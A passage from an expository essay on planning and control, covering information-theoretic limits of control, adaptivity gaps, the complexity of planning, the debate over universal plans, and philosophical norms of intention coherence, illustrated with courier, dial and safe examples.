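This assumption rules out merging, so the law doesn't conflict with the fixed plan for the dial. Ashby himself published a puzzle in which merging occurs. In the puzzle, two ghostly noises, singing and laughter, trouble a house, and the owner can influence them by playing the organ or burning incense. Ashby gave three steps that silence the house when both noises are sounding. Volkov points out that the same three steps silence it from any starting state, a fact that researchers seem to have overlooked for many years.

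Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related limit that allows for merging. They measured uncertainty by entropy, in bits. Not knowing which of two equally likely states a system is in amounts to one bit of uncertainty, and four equally likely states amount to two bits. Let H(X) be the uncertainty about the system before the controller acts and H(X′) the uncertainty afterward. The bound is

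H(X) − H(X′) ≤ F + I,

where F is the greatest reduction that a fixed action can achieve and I is the information the controller has about the starting state. Each bit of information therefore allows at most one further bit of reduction.

Their main example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. The controller can leave it alone or flip it. Neither action brings both positions to the same one, so if the controller always does the same thing, one bit of uncertainty remains and F is zero. A controller that sees the switch can flip it only when it is at 1. The switch then always ends at 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. If a third action set the switch to 0 from either position, the controller could remove the same uncertainty without seeing the switch.

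A sensor that is wrong one time in ten gives about 0.53 bits of information about the switch. If the controller relies on it, the switch ends at 0 nine times out of ten, and about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The controller has again removed as many bits of uncertainty as it received from the sensor.

The proof relies on the controller applying a single action to all the possibilities that remain after its observation. The observation reduces the uncertainty by I on average, and the action can reduce the remaining uncertainty by at most F, so the bound is I + F.

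In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd define F as the largest reduction a fixed action could achieve from any starting distribution, not just the actual one, because an observation may leave the controller with possibilities quite unlike those it began with.

A safe with four possible codes shows the difference. The right code opens it, and a wrong one resets the code at random to any of the four. Suppose someone has narrowed the code to two equally likely options, so she has one bit of uncertainty. If she learns which is right, she opens the safe, leaving no uncertainty. If she guesses, the safe is open half the time and otherwise locked with any of the four codes, which is two bits of uncertainty. One bit of information therefore leaves her with two bits less uncertainty than guessing would. The bound still holds because F is zero. A fixed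 action does best when she already knows the code, and then the uncertainty is zero both before and after.

Entropy also leaves out most of what people want from a plan. The sequence of nine presses removes all uncertainty about the dial, so an observer could not reduce the entropy further but would save 7.5 presses on average. The call to the bridge office gives the courier about 0.88 bits of information whatever her deadline, but that information is worth 10.5 minutes in one case and nothing in another. Touchette and Lloyd claim only that limiting a system's entropy is a prerequisite for controlling it. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of costs.

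The bound is most informative about systems in which every available action increases uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd examine the logistic map, a formula that produces a series of numbers between 0 and 1 by repeatedly replacing x with rx(1 − x). At r = 3.7825 the series is chaotic, so two values that start almost equal soon diverge. A controller can try to keep x near a target of about 0.7355 by changing r slightly at each step. If the series remains chaotic at every permitted value of r, any fixed schedule of changes lets small errors grow. To hold x in place, the controller must gather at least as many bits of information about x at each step as the least chaotic setting adds in uncertainty. In their simulation, they switched on a controller at step 50 that observed x and kept the series near the target. When they switched it off at step 150, the instability returned at once.

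### Adaptivity gaps

A fixed plan may do reasonably well even when observing would help. Computer scientists measure the shortfall with the adaptivity gap. For each problem, they divide the average result of the best plan that uses observations by that of the best fixed plan. The adaptivity gap is the largest value this ratio takes, or the limit it approaches, across all problems of a given kind.

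Suppose a courier has one hour left in her shift and three deliveries to choose from. She earns nothing for a delivery she hasn't finished when the hour ends.

| Delivery | Pay | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | $30 | 20 or 40 minutes, equally likely |
| Short | $10 | 20 minutes |
| Long | $20 | 40 minutes |

She should make the urgent delivery first. If it takes 20 minutes, she has time for the long one and earns $50. If it takes 40, she makes the short one and earns $40. She averages $45, an eighth more than the $40 she can average at best with a fixed order. If she always follows the urgent delivery with the short one, she earns $40 but may leave part of the hour unused. If she always follows it with the long one, she runs out of time on half the days.

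This is a small case of the stochastic knapsack problem, in which someone packs items of known value but uncertain size into a limited space. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák showed that the adaptivity gap for this problem stays below a fixed number, however many items there are. The best fixed order therefore always earns at least a fixed fraction of what the best adaptive plan earns. *Stochastic Knapsack* (2026) cites later work on adaptivity gaps in other problems, including planning routes for gathering information and choosing whom to influence first in a social network.

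Some problems have no such limit. Consider a safe that has n equally likely codes and allows only one attempt, with its code in an envelope on the desk. A person who reads the code and uses it always succeeds, while a person who opens the envelope but dials a code she chose beforehand succeeds with probability 1/n. The first person is n times as likely to succeed, and n can be arbitrarily large. In the delivery problem, by contrast, a surprise changes only how much time is left, and a sensible fixed order still brings in a good part of the money.

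### What observing does to the work of planning

An agent that follows a fixed plan has little to work out while it acts, but finding the plan may have taken a lot of computation. Researchers distinguish three problems and usually measure their size by the number of facts needed to describe a situation.

Unlike classical planning, conformant planning allows several possible initial situations and requires one fixed plan that works from all of them without observations along the way. The plan for the dial is an example. Contingent planning adds observations. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) defines a contingent problem as a conformant problem together with a sensor model, which specifies what the agent may observe after each action in each situation.

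The problems differ in difficulty because the planner has to keep track of different things. Five facts, each true or false, give 32 possible situations, and a classical planner searches for a path through them. A conformant planner has to track the whole set of situations the agent might be in, like the shrinking set of positions in the dial example, and 32 situations can form more than four billion sets. A contingent planner also moves among such sets, but it needs a continuation for every observation the agent might make.

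Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows at most as a power of the problem's size. Conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete (*A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning*, 2016), so the memory it requires can grow exponentially in the worst case. Contingent planning in its general form is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so its worst-case running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential.

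These results depend on how one describes the problem. *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* points out that conformant planning needs only moderate memory if the description lists every situation and transition, since that list may be exponentially long. Even with such a list, the difficulty depends on what the plan has to achieve. Checking whether some sequence brings all the states of an automaton together is quick, but Szykuła notes that checking this for a chosen subset of the states is PSPACE-complete. The quick test for the dial doesn't work here because merging two of the chosen states may send the others to states from which they can't meet.

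Planning without observation is thus provably harder, in the worst case, than planning from a known situation. An agent faces only the classical planning problem if it can see its whole situation before it starts and its actions have predictable effects. Looking at the dial first therefore saves computation as well as presses. Planning becomes harder again when the agent must plan for later observations, at least if it works out every branch in advance. It could also leave some branches until it needs them.

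### When responding is necessary, useful or idle

Responsiveness is necessary when the agent could succeed in each of the situations it might face, but no single sequence of actions succeeds in all of them. The switch that the controller can only flip or leave alone and the two bridges that are never open at the same time are both examples. The agent must also be able to find out enough, early enough, to act differently. If the bridge office doesn't answer the phone, the courier choosing between the two bridges can only pick the one more likely to be open.

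Even if a fixed plan is sure to succeed, responding to circumstances is useful when its benefits, usually savings of time or effort, outweigh its drawbacks. When no plan is sure to succeed, responding can also make success more likely. For example, a courier with no guaranteed route may do better by listening to a radio report that is right nine times out of ten.

Observing doesn't help an agent that would do the same thing whatever it learned, or whose different responses would serve its purposes equally well. This can happen because the actions remove the differences between situations, as walls and low obstacles do, or because the goal is easy to meet. For example, a courier with 40 minutes gains nothing from a call that a courier in a hurry should make.

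All three verdicts depend on the list of situations and effects that the planner started from. Fixed plans that merge situations can tolerate some surprises not on the list. If somebody reaches into the box and turns the dial during the nine presses, the agent can undo the effect by repeating all nine, even without knowing about the interference. A change in what the actions do is more serious. If button b breaks, no sequence of presses will take all four possible positions to the same one, and someone who can't see the dial can't tell that the plan has failed. Someone who can see it doesn't need button b, because button a alone will take the dial from any position to 0 in at most three presses.

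## How much of a plan should be settled before acting?

An agent that has to respond to circumstances can plan its responses before it acts, or wait until it knows what the circumstances are. Prepared responses are quick to use, but the agent may have to prepare them for a great many situations that might never arise.

### How branches multiply

Suppose a courier's round has ten stops, and at each stop the customer is either in or out. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of ins and outs. With twenty stops, there are over a million.

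She needs separate branches only where earlier stops affect what she should do next. If she leaves undelivered parcels with a neighbor, the rule "if the customer is out, try next door" covers the whole round. If she takes the parcels back to the depot and has to reserve shelf space for them, only the number of customers who were out matters, which gives eleven cases. But if she has to revisit everyone who was out, each of the 1,024 sequences may need a different route.

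Some sequences are also much more likely than others. If each customer is out one day in ten, independently of the rest, then on 93% of days no more than two will be out. Only 56 of the 1,024 sequences have two or fewer customers out, so she could prepare for those and improvise on the remaining days. If each customer is as likely to be out as in, the same 56 sequences cover only about 5% of days.

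### The dispute over universal plans

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed planning for every situation before the robot acts. A universal plan is a policy that a program works out from the same kind of action descriptions that classical planners use. According to Schoppers, one universal plan compactly represents every classical plan, and the environment's behavior determines which part the robot carries out. In his example, a robot stacks toy blocks while a baby wanders about, knocking them down or moving them. Whatever the baby does, the robot finds the new situation in its plan and continues from there.

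Two years later, Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* that such plans would be far too large. Suppose a robot has n sensors, each reading 0 or 1, and only has to decide whether to act. If every combination of readings can occur, there are 2ⁿ situations. A universal plan gives one of two answers for each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible plans.

Ginsberg then counted the electronic circuits that could store them. A circuit consists of gates, each with two inputs and one output, so there are 16 types of gate. In a circuit with g gates, each input can come from any of the g gates or n sensors, and so can the final signal to act. There are therefore at most

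16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

circuits with g gates. Most universal plans need a circuit large enough for this number to reach 2^(2ⁿ). With 20 sensors, that takes about 31,000 gates, and with 40 sensors about 15 billion. The size nearly doubles with each additional sensor.

The count applies to a plan picked at random from all possible plans. *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) replied that useful plans are not random. Chapman pointed out that the same reasoning would make vision impossible, because the computation required would grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure. Many combinations of pixels never occur, and a program can treat many of the others alike. Chapman also noted that an agent with some memory doesn't have to choose its action from its current sensor readings alone.

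He illustrated this with one of Ginsberg's own examples. Ginsberg had argued that stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake" would be hard for a universal plan, because nine blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 possible arrangements. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of labeled blocks. His demonstration used 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and he reported that Blockhead acts correctly in all of them. The part of Blockhead that decides what to do is a circuit of 152 gates.

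Blockhead uses markers to track a few places in the scene. One marks the next block to copy, and another marks a spare block with the same label. The program moves a third marker from the spare block to the top of its stack. If the second and third markers are in different places, something is on top of the spare block, so Blockhead puts the top block on the table and checks again. Once the spare block is clear, Blockhead adds it to the copy and moves on to the next label. Because it does the same thing with every block it clears away, it never represents which blocks were in the way or how many there were, and one rule covers an enormous number of arrangements.

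The 152 gates don't include the part of the program that finds blocks and moves markers. That part reads the blocks' positions from the simulation instead of using real vision. Ginsberg had already complained that an earlier solution by Nilsson relied on sensors designed for the problem, such as one that reported how much of "fruitcake" was finished. Chapman answered that his marker operations, apart from reading letters, would be useful in many tasks and have counterparts in human vision. Even so, he called the problem trivial. Blockhead shows that a policy for a vast number of situations can be small when only a few facts matter, but it doesn't show how often only a few facts matter.

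Ginsberg thought it was rare and used the baby to explain why. Suppose he puts down the first block, and the baby moves it while he gets the second. He puts it back, and the baby moves it again. Eventually he will try something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or shutting the baby in the bathroom. What he should do depends on where the baby is and even on whose baby it is, because he can discipline his own more effectively than someone else's. Facts unrelated to stacking blocks have become relevant, and a designer would have had to foresee them all.

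Schoppers (1989), *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, makes a more modest case for universal plans. Schoppers argued that caching, or storing ready-made responses to whole classes of situations, saves time during action but uses more storage space. He found both extremes of this trade-off undesirable but defended using more space. Ginsberg accepted planning for all the reasonably likely contingencies, or even the "vaguely likely ones", and objected only to trying to cover everything. An agent with an incomplete store can have an entry that calls a planner when nothing else applies, as Nilsson had suggested. Ginsberg (1989), *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, presents the distinction between plans that cover all situations and plans that store results for some of them as common ground.

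Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) later made the trade-off between time and space precise in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*. They considered universal plans whose size and running time grow no faster than a power of the problem's size. They defined three standards of completeness, which roughly means reaching the goal whenever it can be reached, and proved that such plans can't meet even the weakest standard in general unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of classes of increasingly hard computational problems, and most computer scientists believe the classes are different.

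According to *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, universal plans that meet the strongest standard are trivial to construct if either the space limit or the time limit is removed. With unlimited space, a designer can list every situation along with the right action. If time is unlimited instead, the "universal plan" can be a planning program that starts afresh from whatever situation the agent is in. The theorem concerns planning problems in general, so it is compatible with Blockhead, which is small and fast at one kind of task.

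### Rule books and reasoners

The AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have made arguments similar in form to Ginsberg's. Yudkowsky considers someone who doesn't trust a bureaucrat to pursue a goal honestly, so they work out which actions would achieve it and give the bureaucrat rules instead of the goal. But the world is complicated, so even a simple goal may require complicated behavior. A rule book that did as well as an intelligent agent pursuing the goal would need an unmanageable number of "if you observe this, do that" rules, even for a reader with a perfect memory.

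This argument is about how well rules work, but there are other reasons for having them. If a courier company's rule is never to leave a parcel on a doorstep, a customer can predict what the courier will do. The company may keep the rule even if its couriers would sometimes do better by using their judgment.

Soares gives the example of a biologist planning a series of experiments. A plan that settled everything in advance would have to specify the next experiment for every possible result of the previous one, so it would soon become enormous. It would also take too long to write. A surprising result may force the biologist to rethink her theory, and she would have to do that rethinking in advance for every possible surprise, including those that never occur. It is far easier to describe a reasoner who runs an experiment, thinks about the actual result and decides what to do next. Soares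 therefore regards a reasoner as a compressed plan. Similarly, a chess program is tiny compared with a list of its replies to every possible game, and it has to run again after each of the opponent's moves. Soares also connects this argument to what such a system wants, but the point about size doesn't depend on that.

Blockhead's circuit is a compressed plan too. It answers almost at once because someone has already found out which few facts matter. Soares's biologist can't know in advance which facts matter, because her experiments are meant to find that out. She can still settle a good deal beforehand, such as the first experiment, the budget and her reporting deadline.

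### The arithmetic of many steps

A long plan can fail at any of its steps. Suppose a plan has ten necessary steps, each with an independent 90% chance of working. The chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

If each step of a ten-step plan works nine times out of ten, and has one backup that works just as often whatever made the step fail, then a step and its backup both fail only one time in a hundred. The backups raise the plan's chance of success to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

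These backups add little to the plan's length. If each of ten steps has a main method and one backup, there are 1,024 ways to get through them, but the plan needs only twenty instructions because each backup leads back to the main plan. If a traveler's car won't start, she takes a taxi to the station and then continues as planned. This works only if the backup supplies everything that later steps needed from the original method. If she had planned to leave her luggage in the car all day, the taxi gets her to the station, but she still needs somewhere to keep the luggage, so the plan needs a separate branch.

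The figures change when failures are not independent. In the following table, each of the ten steps still works 90% of the time.

| How failures are related | Success without backups | Success with one backup for each step |
|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 35% | 90% |
| The ten steps fail together, on one day in ten; each backup works independently 90% of the time | 90% | 93% |
| Exactly one step fails each day; its backup works 90% of the time | 0% | 90% |
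| The ten steps are independent, but when one fails, its backup works only half the time | 35% | 60% |

If one cause can stop every step, such as a storm that closes all the roads, a long plan is no riskier than a short one. Backups for single steps then help little, and the agent would do better with an alternative to the whole plan. Backups are also less useful when they tend to fail for the same reason as the step they replace. A ferry is a poor backup for a bridge that closes in high winds, because the same winds may stop the ferry.

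An agent doesn't remove a way to fail by leaving a necessary step out of its plan. A traveler catching a train has to get to the station whether or not her plan mentions it. But an agent adds ways to fail when it commits to details the goal doesn't require. A plan to take the 8:10 train can fail when a plan to take any train that arrives before ten would succeed.

The arithmetic also doesn't show that the agent should choose its backups in advance. If each of ten steps fails one time in ten, about one step fails per attempt, so an agent that prepares ten backups will use only about one. An agent that could find an equally good alternative after a failure would succeed just as often, but would have to think of only one backup on average.

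Preparing a backup is worthwhile if it costs less than the trouble it is expected to save. If c is the cost of preparing, p the chance of needing the backup, and d the extra cost of having to find one later, the agent should prepare when

c < p × d.

Suppose it takes the courier two minutes at the depot to look up the ferry times, and she would lose half an hour if she reached the river without them and found both bridges closed. If both bridges are closed one day in ten, looking up the times saves three minutes on average, so it is worth doing. If they are closed one day in fifty, it saves about half a minute, so it isn't. Some backups are impractical to arrange once they are needed, such as a spare tire that a driver has left at home.

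### Plans that rely on the user's judgment

How much a plan has to spell out also depends on who will carry it out. Agre and Chapman distinguish two views of how plans are used. On the plan-as-program view, carrying out a plan is like running a computer program. The executive, the part of the system that acts, follows the instructions exactly and hands control back to the planner when something goes wrong. As they put it, "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb." Since the executive can't fill any gaps, the planner has to include every detail before it can see the situation in which the details will matter.

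They prefer the plan-as-communication view, on which a plan is more like directions that one person gives another. They asked three people who didn't know the area to walk from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away, using directions that fit in a single sentence. All three found the station, although Essex Street had no sign at the corner where they had to cross it, and a fence forced a short detour that the directions left out. The directions also included a left turn "up the hill" without specifying which hill, but only one was visible from that point.

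This small demonstration used an easy walk, where a wrong turn would have wasted a few minutes. Still, it shows how much a plan can leave out when its user can see the surroundings and has common sense. A plan for someone who had never crossed a street would have to be much longer.

Agre and Chapman also filmed pairs of people playing video games in which they moved through a maze and fought monsters together. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn left at once. Sometimes the doorway was still some way ahead, or the player first turned right to deal with a monster that would have shot her in the back. If the only possible turn was to the right, she might turn right, assuming her partner had mixed up the words. Agre and Chapman observe that a viewer would generally agree that the players had followed the instructions, although a machine that matched actions to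 words would have counted many of these moves as errors.

In his reply to Ginsberg, Chapman concluded that a plan needs to cover only the points at which the right thing to do isn't clear, because people who use plans can usually be trusted to act sensibly. A plan can therefore be much simpler than the activity it describes, and much easier to make.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman takes a similar view in *Plans and Situated Actions*. She uses "situated action" to mean what people actually do in particular circumstances, which is to improvise responses to other people and to events. She compares a plan to a map in a passage from the 1987 edition, quoted in Svein's *planer og situert handling* (2023). A map helps a traveler decide where to go, but it would be absurd to claim that it controlled her movements.

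Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, defended the older view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols that stand for things in the world. They understood writers on situated action to claim that planning and internal representations are irrelevant to everyday activity, and that such activity cannot be explained in terms of symbols. They replied that symbolic systems had never been limited to making a complete plan and then carrying it out. Such a system can act without a plan when a perception directly triggers an action. It can also alternate constantly between perceiving, thinking and acting, with or without a long-term strategy, and can adapt any strategy it has to what happens. Vera and Simon added that the programs usually cited as examples of situated action are themselves symbolic, and they doubted that researchers could extend the more limited ones to complex tasks.

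Their reply is strong against anyone who thinks improvisation rules out representation. The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests on how much to settle in advance. Agre and Chapman accept that many activities require plans, and *Plans and Situated Actions* treats plans as products of action and resources for it. Neither side holds that people carry out complete plans mechanically. They still disagree, mostly about what goes on inside an agent when it improvises.

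If plans are resources that work because their users interpret them sensibly, we still need to explain how users do that. Agre and Chapman suggest that the ability grows out of using language in shared activities, and that following one's own plan is much like following another person's directions. They present this as a hypothesis and describe their ideas as starting points. The advice to write brief plans is of little use to a designer whose machine can't yet interpret brief instructions sensibly.

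### Settling the outline first

In hierarchical planning, an agent settles the main steps first and the details later. A robot sent to another part of a building might first settle only which corridor to take and which door to go through, then work out how to get round a chair in the corridor when it reaches one.

Planning the large steps before the small ones can greatly reduce the amount of search. Suppose a task takes twelve small steps with three options at each. A program that considered every combination would have to examine 3¹², or 531,441. Now suppose the task divides into four large steps, each with three options and each made up of three small steps. The program can choose among 3⁴ = 81 outlines and then, for each large step in the chosen outline, among 3³ = 27 ways of carrying it out, for a total of 81 + 4 × 27 = 189 combinations. It could start acting after examining 108 of them,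 when it has an outline and the details of the first large step.

The saving depends on being able to plan each large step independently of the others. Agre and Chapman describe this requirement as a contract. The planner assumes that "cross the river" will get the courier to the other side, and leaves the method to a smaller plan. They doubt that designers can write such plans for complicated surroundings, because each smaller plan has to fulfil its contract in all circumstances. Details can also affect the order of the large steps. A courier may plan to collect a second parcel and then deliver the first, but if the second parcel turns out to fill the van, she won't be able to reach the first one behind it. She should have delivered the first parcel before collecting the second, but she couldn't have known this from the outline.

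Bratman's case for partial plans rests on limited time and the need to coordinate, not on large steps being independent. In his example of the trip home, settling the flight early is useful because other decisions depend on it. Deciding on Friday whether to take a cab or a bus would gain him little, and by Sunday he will know more about the traffic and how long his meeting will last.

The same considerations apply to the courier. She should fix the delivery time early if the customer has to stay at home for it, and reserve a place on the ferry early if places tend to run out. She can choose her streets as she drives, when she can see the traffic and easily change her mind. But an option may disappear while she leaves a decision open. If the ferry is full by noon and she waits until one o'clock to choose between the ferry and the bridge, she will have to take the bridge.

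## Must the parts of a plan reinforce one another?

A courier can't always settle the outline of her plan and leave the details for later, because the parts of a plan affect one another. Views differ on how closely the parts must fit together. On a modest view, they must not conflict; on a stronger one, each must serve the plan's end; and on the strongest, each must make the others more effective.

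### Conflicting steps and idle steps

Two steps conflict when the agent can't carry out both, or when one undoes something the other needs, as in the Sussman anomaly. A courier who plans to be at two addresses at noon will miss one of her appointments.

Even so, someone can do well by pursuing two goals when he can't reach both. In his 1987 book, Bratman describes a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, and he knows this. He still has a better chance of hitting one by trying for both than by concentrating on a single game. Bratman concludes that the man tries to hit each target without intending to hit each. His plan is to make both attempts, and the attempts don't conflict.

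A plan can also succeed even if one of its steps does nothing to achieve the end. If the courier's plan includes a stop for coffee, the parcel still arrives, just a little later. Leaving out a necessary step does more harm, and the norm of means-end coherence is about such omissions.

### What the norms require

Brunero, in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, illustrates means-end coherence with his son, who intends to go for a bike ride. The boy believes that he will go only if he does his chores, and that he won't do them unless he intends to, but he doesn't intend to do them. Brunero states the norm roughly as follows. Rationality requires that

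if someone intends an end E and believes that intending M is necessary for E, then she intends M.

This requirement applies to the whole combination of attitudes. The boy can meet it equally well by intending to do his chores, giving up the ride, or ceasing to believe that the ride depends on the chores.

A plan can be fully coherent even if different steps would have worked better. Brunero imagines that he wants to change a college policy and that the most effective way would be to get rid of some administrators. He isn't irrational if he lobbies the Faculty Senate instead, because he has other aims and values.

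Besides consistency and means-end coherence, *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* lists agglomerativity, which concerns combining intentions. Someone who intends to go to the bank this afternoon and intends to go to the library should be able to intend to do both.

### Kolodny's challenge and Bratman's reply

In *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008), Kolodny argued that there are no such norms beyond a person's reasons for her ends and means. Suppose the courier intends to be both at the depot and at a customer's door across the river at noon. We can explain her mistake without a norm against conflicting intentions. At most one of the two can succeed, so she has no good reason to keep both.

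A similar argument applies to means. If she has good reason to deliver a parcel and can do so only by crossing the river, she has good reason to cross. If the delivery isn't worth the crossing, she doesn't have good enough reason to deliver. Either way, she fails to respond to her reasons if she intends to deliver but not to cross.

In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip distinguish structural rationality, which is coherence, from substantive rationality, which is responding to reasons. They observe that philosophers once assumed rationality is about responding to reasons, then widely rejected the idea, and have recently returned to it.

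Ties are a difficult case for Kolodny's side. Suppose two customers have equally good claims on the courier's time at noon. She has adequate reason to intend to meet either one, so neither intention is a mistake on its own, and a norm against combining them seems to explain what is wrong with having both. Kolodny's side can answer that once she intends to meet one customer, also intending to meet the other would achieve nothing.

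If people always have a reason to be coherent, defenders of the norms should be able to say what it is, but this is difficult. Brunero points out that coherence doesn't always make people better off, since someone who thinks he ought to pursue a harmful end would do more harm by intending it. Coherence may show a kind of virtue, but that isn't obviously a reason to be coherent. In Kolodny's example, a mafioso's crime would show courage, and that is no reason for him to commit it. Kolodny also finds it outlandish to value an orderly mind for its own sake, alongside pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

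Bratman's reply in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017) begins with the value of governing one's own life. People govern themselves when their own practical standpoint, including their plans and general policies, guides what they think and do. A standpoint can do this only if it is coherent enough to establish where "the person himself stands" on the matter at hand, a phrase Bratman takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The boy seems to favor going for a ride, since he intends to go, but he also seems to rule it out, since he doesn't intend to do the chores he thinks it requires. It is therefore unclear where he stands on the ride, so he isn't governing himself in that matter. If he has a reason to govern himself, he has a reason to make his intentions coherent.

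Bratman (2009), in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, treats coherence as part of self-governance rather than a means to it, so a person's reason to be coherent doesn't depend on coherence having further benefits. He claims only that people *normally* have this reason in a particular case, and he contrasts his view with the "myth theories" of Kolodny and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz.

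The word "normally" matters because of an example from the philosopher Kieran Setiya. A smoker can't change his intention to smoke or his belief that he must intend to buy a pack in order to smoke, so he can become coherent only by intending to buy one. If he ought always to be coherent, it seems to follow that he ought to intend to buy cigarettes, which is implausible. Bratman replies that someone with such a compulsion can't govern himself in this part of his life, so he doesn't have the usual reason to be coherent there.

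Brunero objects that some people are incoherent even though their standpoint is clear. For example, a woman may have set her heart on a trip abroad yet never intend to renew her passport. Bratman could answer that a standpoint includes plans as well as wishes, so hers is unclear after all. But the more technical the idea of a standpoint becomes, the less obvious it is why she should care about having a clear one.

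Brunero also argues that Bratman's account leaves too many people open to criticism. In his example, Sally is torn between a fulfilling career in philosophy and a job in Silicon Valley that would let her give more to charity. If lacking a clear standpoint is a weighty reason against incoherence, it should be an equally weighty reason against ambivalence, but Brunero sees nothing wrong with Sally. Bratman has a partial answer, because a decision can settle what a person's values leave open. He discusses Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French but can't rank the two. On Bratman's view, the young man governs himself when he chooses, because one of his basic values guides the choice. Sally could likewise settle on philosophy and still have mixed feelings.

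According to Brunero's *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, cognitivists instead derive norms on intentions from norms on beliefs. If intending to do something involves believing that you will do it, then a courier who intends to keep two appointments in different places at noon has inconsistent beliefs about where she will be. This explanation is weaker if people can intend things they aren't sure they will do. For example, a man may intend to post a letter on the way home while doubting that he will remember.

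None of these views requires the parts of a plan to make one another more effective. Bratman requires only that they mesh. In one of his examples, someone decides in advance how to answer certain questions in an evening interview and fills in the details when the time comes. The details only have to be compatible with the earlier decisions.

### When one part makes another more valuable

Two parts of a plan are complementary when having one raises the gain from adding the other. Suppose a courier company is considering replacing its vans with cargo bikes and opening a small depot in the city center. Bikes alone would cost it $2,000 a month, because the present depot is too far out. A central depot alone would cost it $1,000 a month, because the vans would get stuck in the narrow streets. Together, the two changes would earn it an extra $5,000 a month.

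Let f be the monthly gain in thousands of dollars. Bikes change it by −2 without the central depot and by 5 − (−1) = 6 with it. A and B are complementary because

f(both) − f(B only) > f(A only) − f(neither).

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used a general form of this idea in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990) to explain why firms adopt flexible machinery, short production runs and small inventories together. Suppose x and y are two plans that each give a level for every part. Let x ∨ y be the plan that takes the higher of the two levels for each part, and x ∧ y the plan that takes the lower. The function f is supermodular if

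f(x ∨ y) + f(x ∧ y) ≥ f(x) + f(y)

for every pair of plans. If x is "A only" and y is "B only", then x ∨ y is both changes and x ∧ y is neither.

A manager who tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never find the best plan here, because each change loses money on its own. If each change alone earned $1,000 and both together earned $5,000, they would still be complementary, but she would reach the best plan in two steps. She misses it only when the interaction is strong enough to turn two separate losses into a combined gain. She can avoid this by considering both changes together.

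Complementary parts also make a plan vulnerable to the loss of any one of them. If the landlord takes back the central depot, the company is left with only the bikes. It goes from gaining $5,000 a month to losing $2,000, which is worse than if it had changed nothing.

Other plans succeed even though their parts don't reinforce one another. The last column of the table shows f(both) + f(neither) − f(first only) − f(second only), which is positive when the parts are complementary.

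| Parts of the plan | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikes and central depot (thousands of dollars a month) | 0 | −2 | −1 | 5 | 8 |
| Two necessary steps, each 90% reliable (chance of success) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% | 81 points |
| Deliveries to two unrelated customers (pay) | $0 | $10 | $10 | $20 | $0 |
| Two independent routes, each 90% reliable (chance of success) | 0% | 90% | 90% | 99% | −81 points |

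Steps joined by a causal link are an extreme case of complementarity, because one is worthless without the other. The two routes, by contrast, are substitutes, because each raises the chance of success by 90 percentage points on its own but by only 9 when the other is already available. The plan with both routes is still very reliable, because each can work even if the other fails. The parts of an effective plan therefore don't always reinforce one another.

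Many plans contain both substitutes and complements. Suppose a plan has two necessary steps, each with a main method and an independent backup, and each method and backup works 90% of the time. Each backup is a substitute for its main method, but the two backups are slightly complementary, because adding a backup for the first step raises the plan's chance of success by 8.1 percentage points if the second step has no backup and by 8.9 if it has one.

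### Choosing the most coherent plan

In *Deliberative coherence*, Millgram and Thagard (1996) argue that choosing the right plan is often choosing the more coherent one. They implemented their theory in a program modeled on ECHO, Thagard's earlier program for evaluating competing explanations. *Inference to the best plan* presents the same theory and says that, unlike classical decision theory, it evaluates goals as well as actions.

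In this theory, an action coheres with a goal that it helps to achieve, and actions that together achieve a goal cohere with each other. Two actions or goals are incoherent if the person can't do or achieve both. Some goals also have a priority of their own. The program divides all the actions and goals into those it accepts and those it rejects. A division satisfies a positive constraint between two of them if it accepts both or rejects both, and a negative constraint if it accepts only one. The most coherent division is the one whose satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

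Suppose the courier wants to deliver a parcel on time and have lunch with a friend who works near the south bridge. The north bridge serves the delivery (weight 3), the south bridge serves the lunch (weight 2), and she can't take both bridges (weight 4). Accepting the delivery as a goal adds 3 for its priority, and accepting the lunch adds 1. These are the five most coherent of the sixteen possible divisions.

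| What she accepts | Total weight |
|---|---|
| North bridge, delivery | 12 |
| North bridge, delivery, lunch | 11 |
| South bridge, lunch | 10 |
| South bridge, delivery, lunch | 10 |
| Everything | 9 |

In the best division, she gives up the goal of having lunch, not just her route to it. This bears on instrumentalism, the view that practical reasoning only finds means to ends that a person already has.

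Each additional element doubles the number of divisions, so Millgram and Thagard's program uses a network instead of checking them all. Every action and goal has a unit with an activation between −1 and 1, which starts near zero. Positive links join coherent units and negative links join incoherent ones. A special unit that is always active has a link to each goal with its own priority. In every round, the program computes the input to each unit j,

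net(j) = Σ w(i, j) × a(i),

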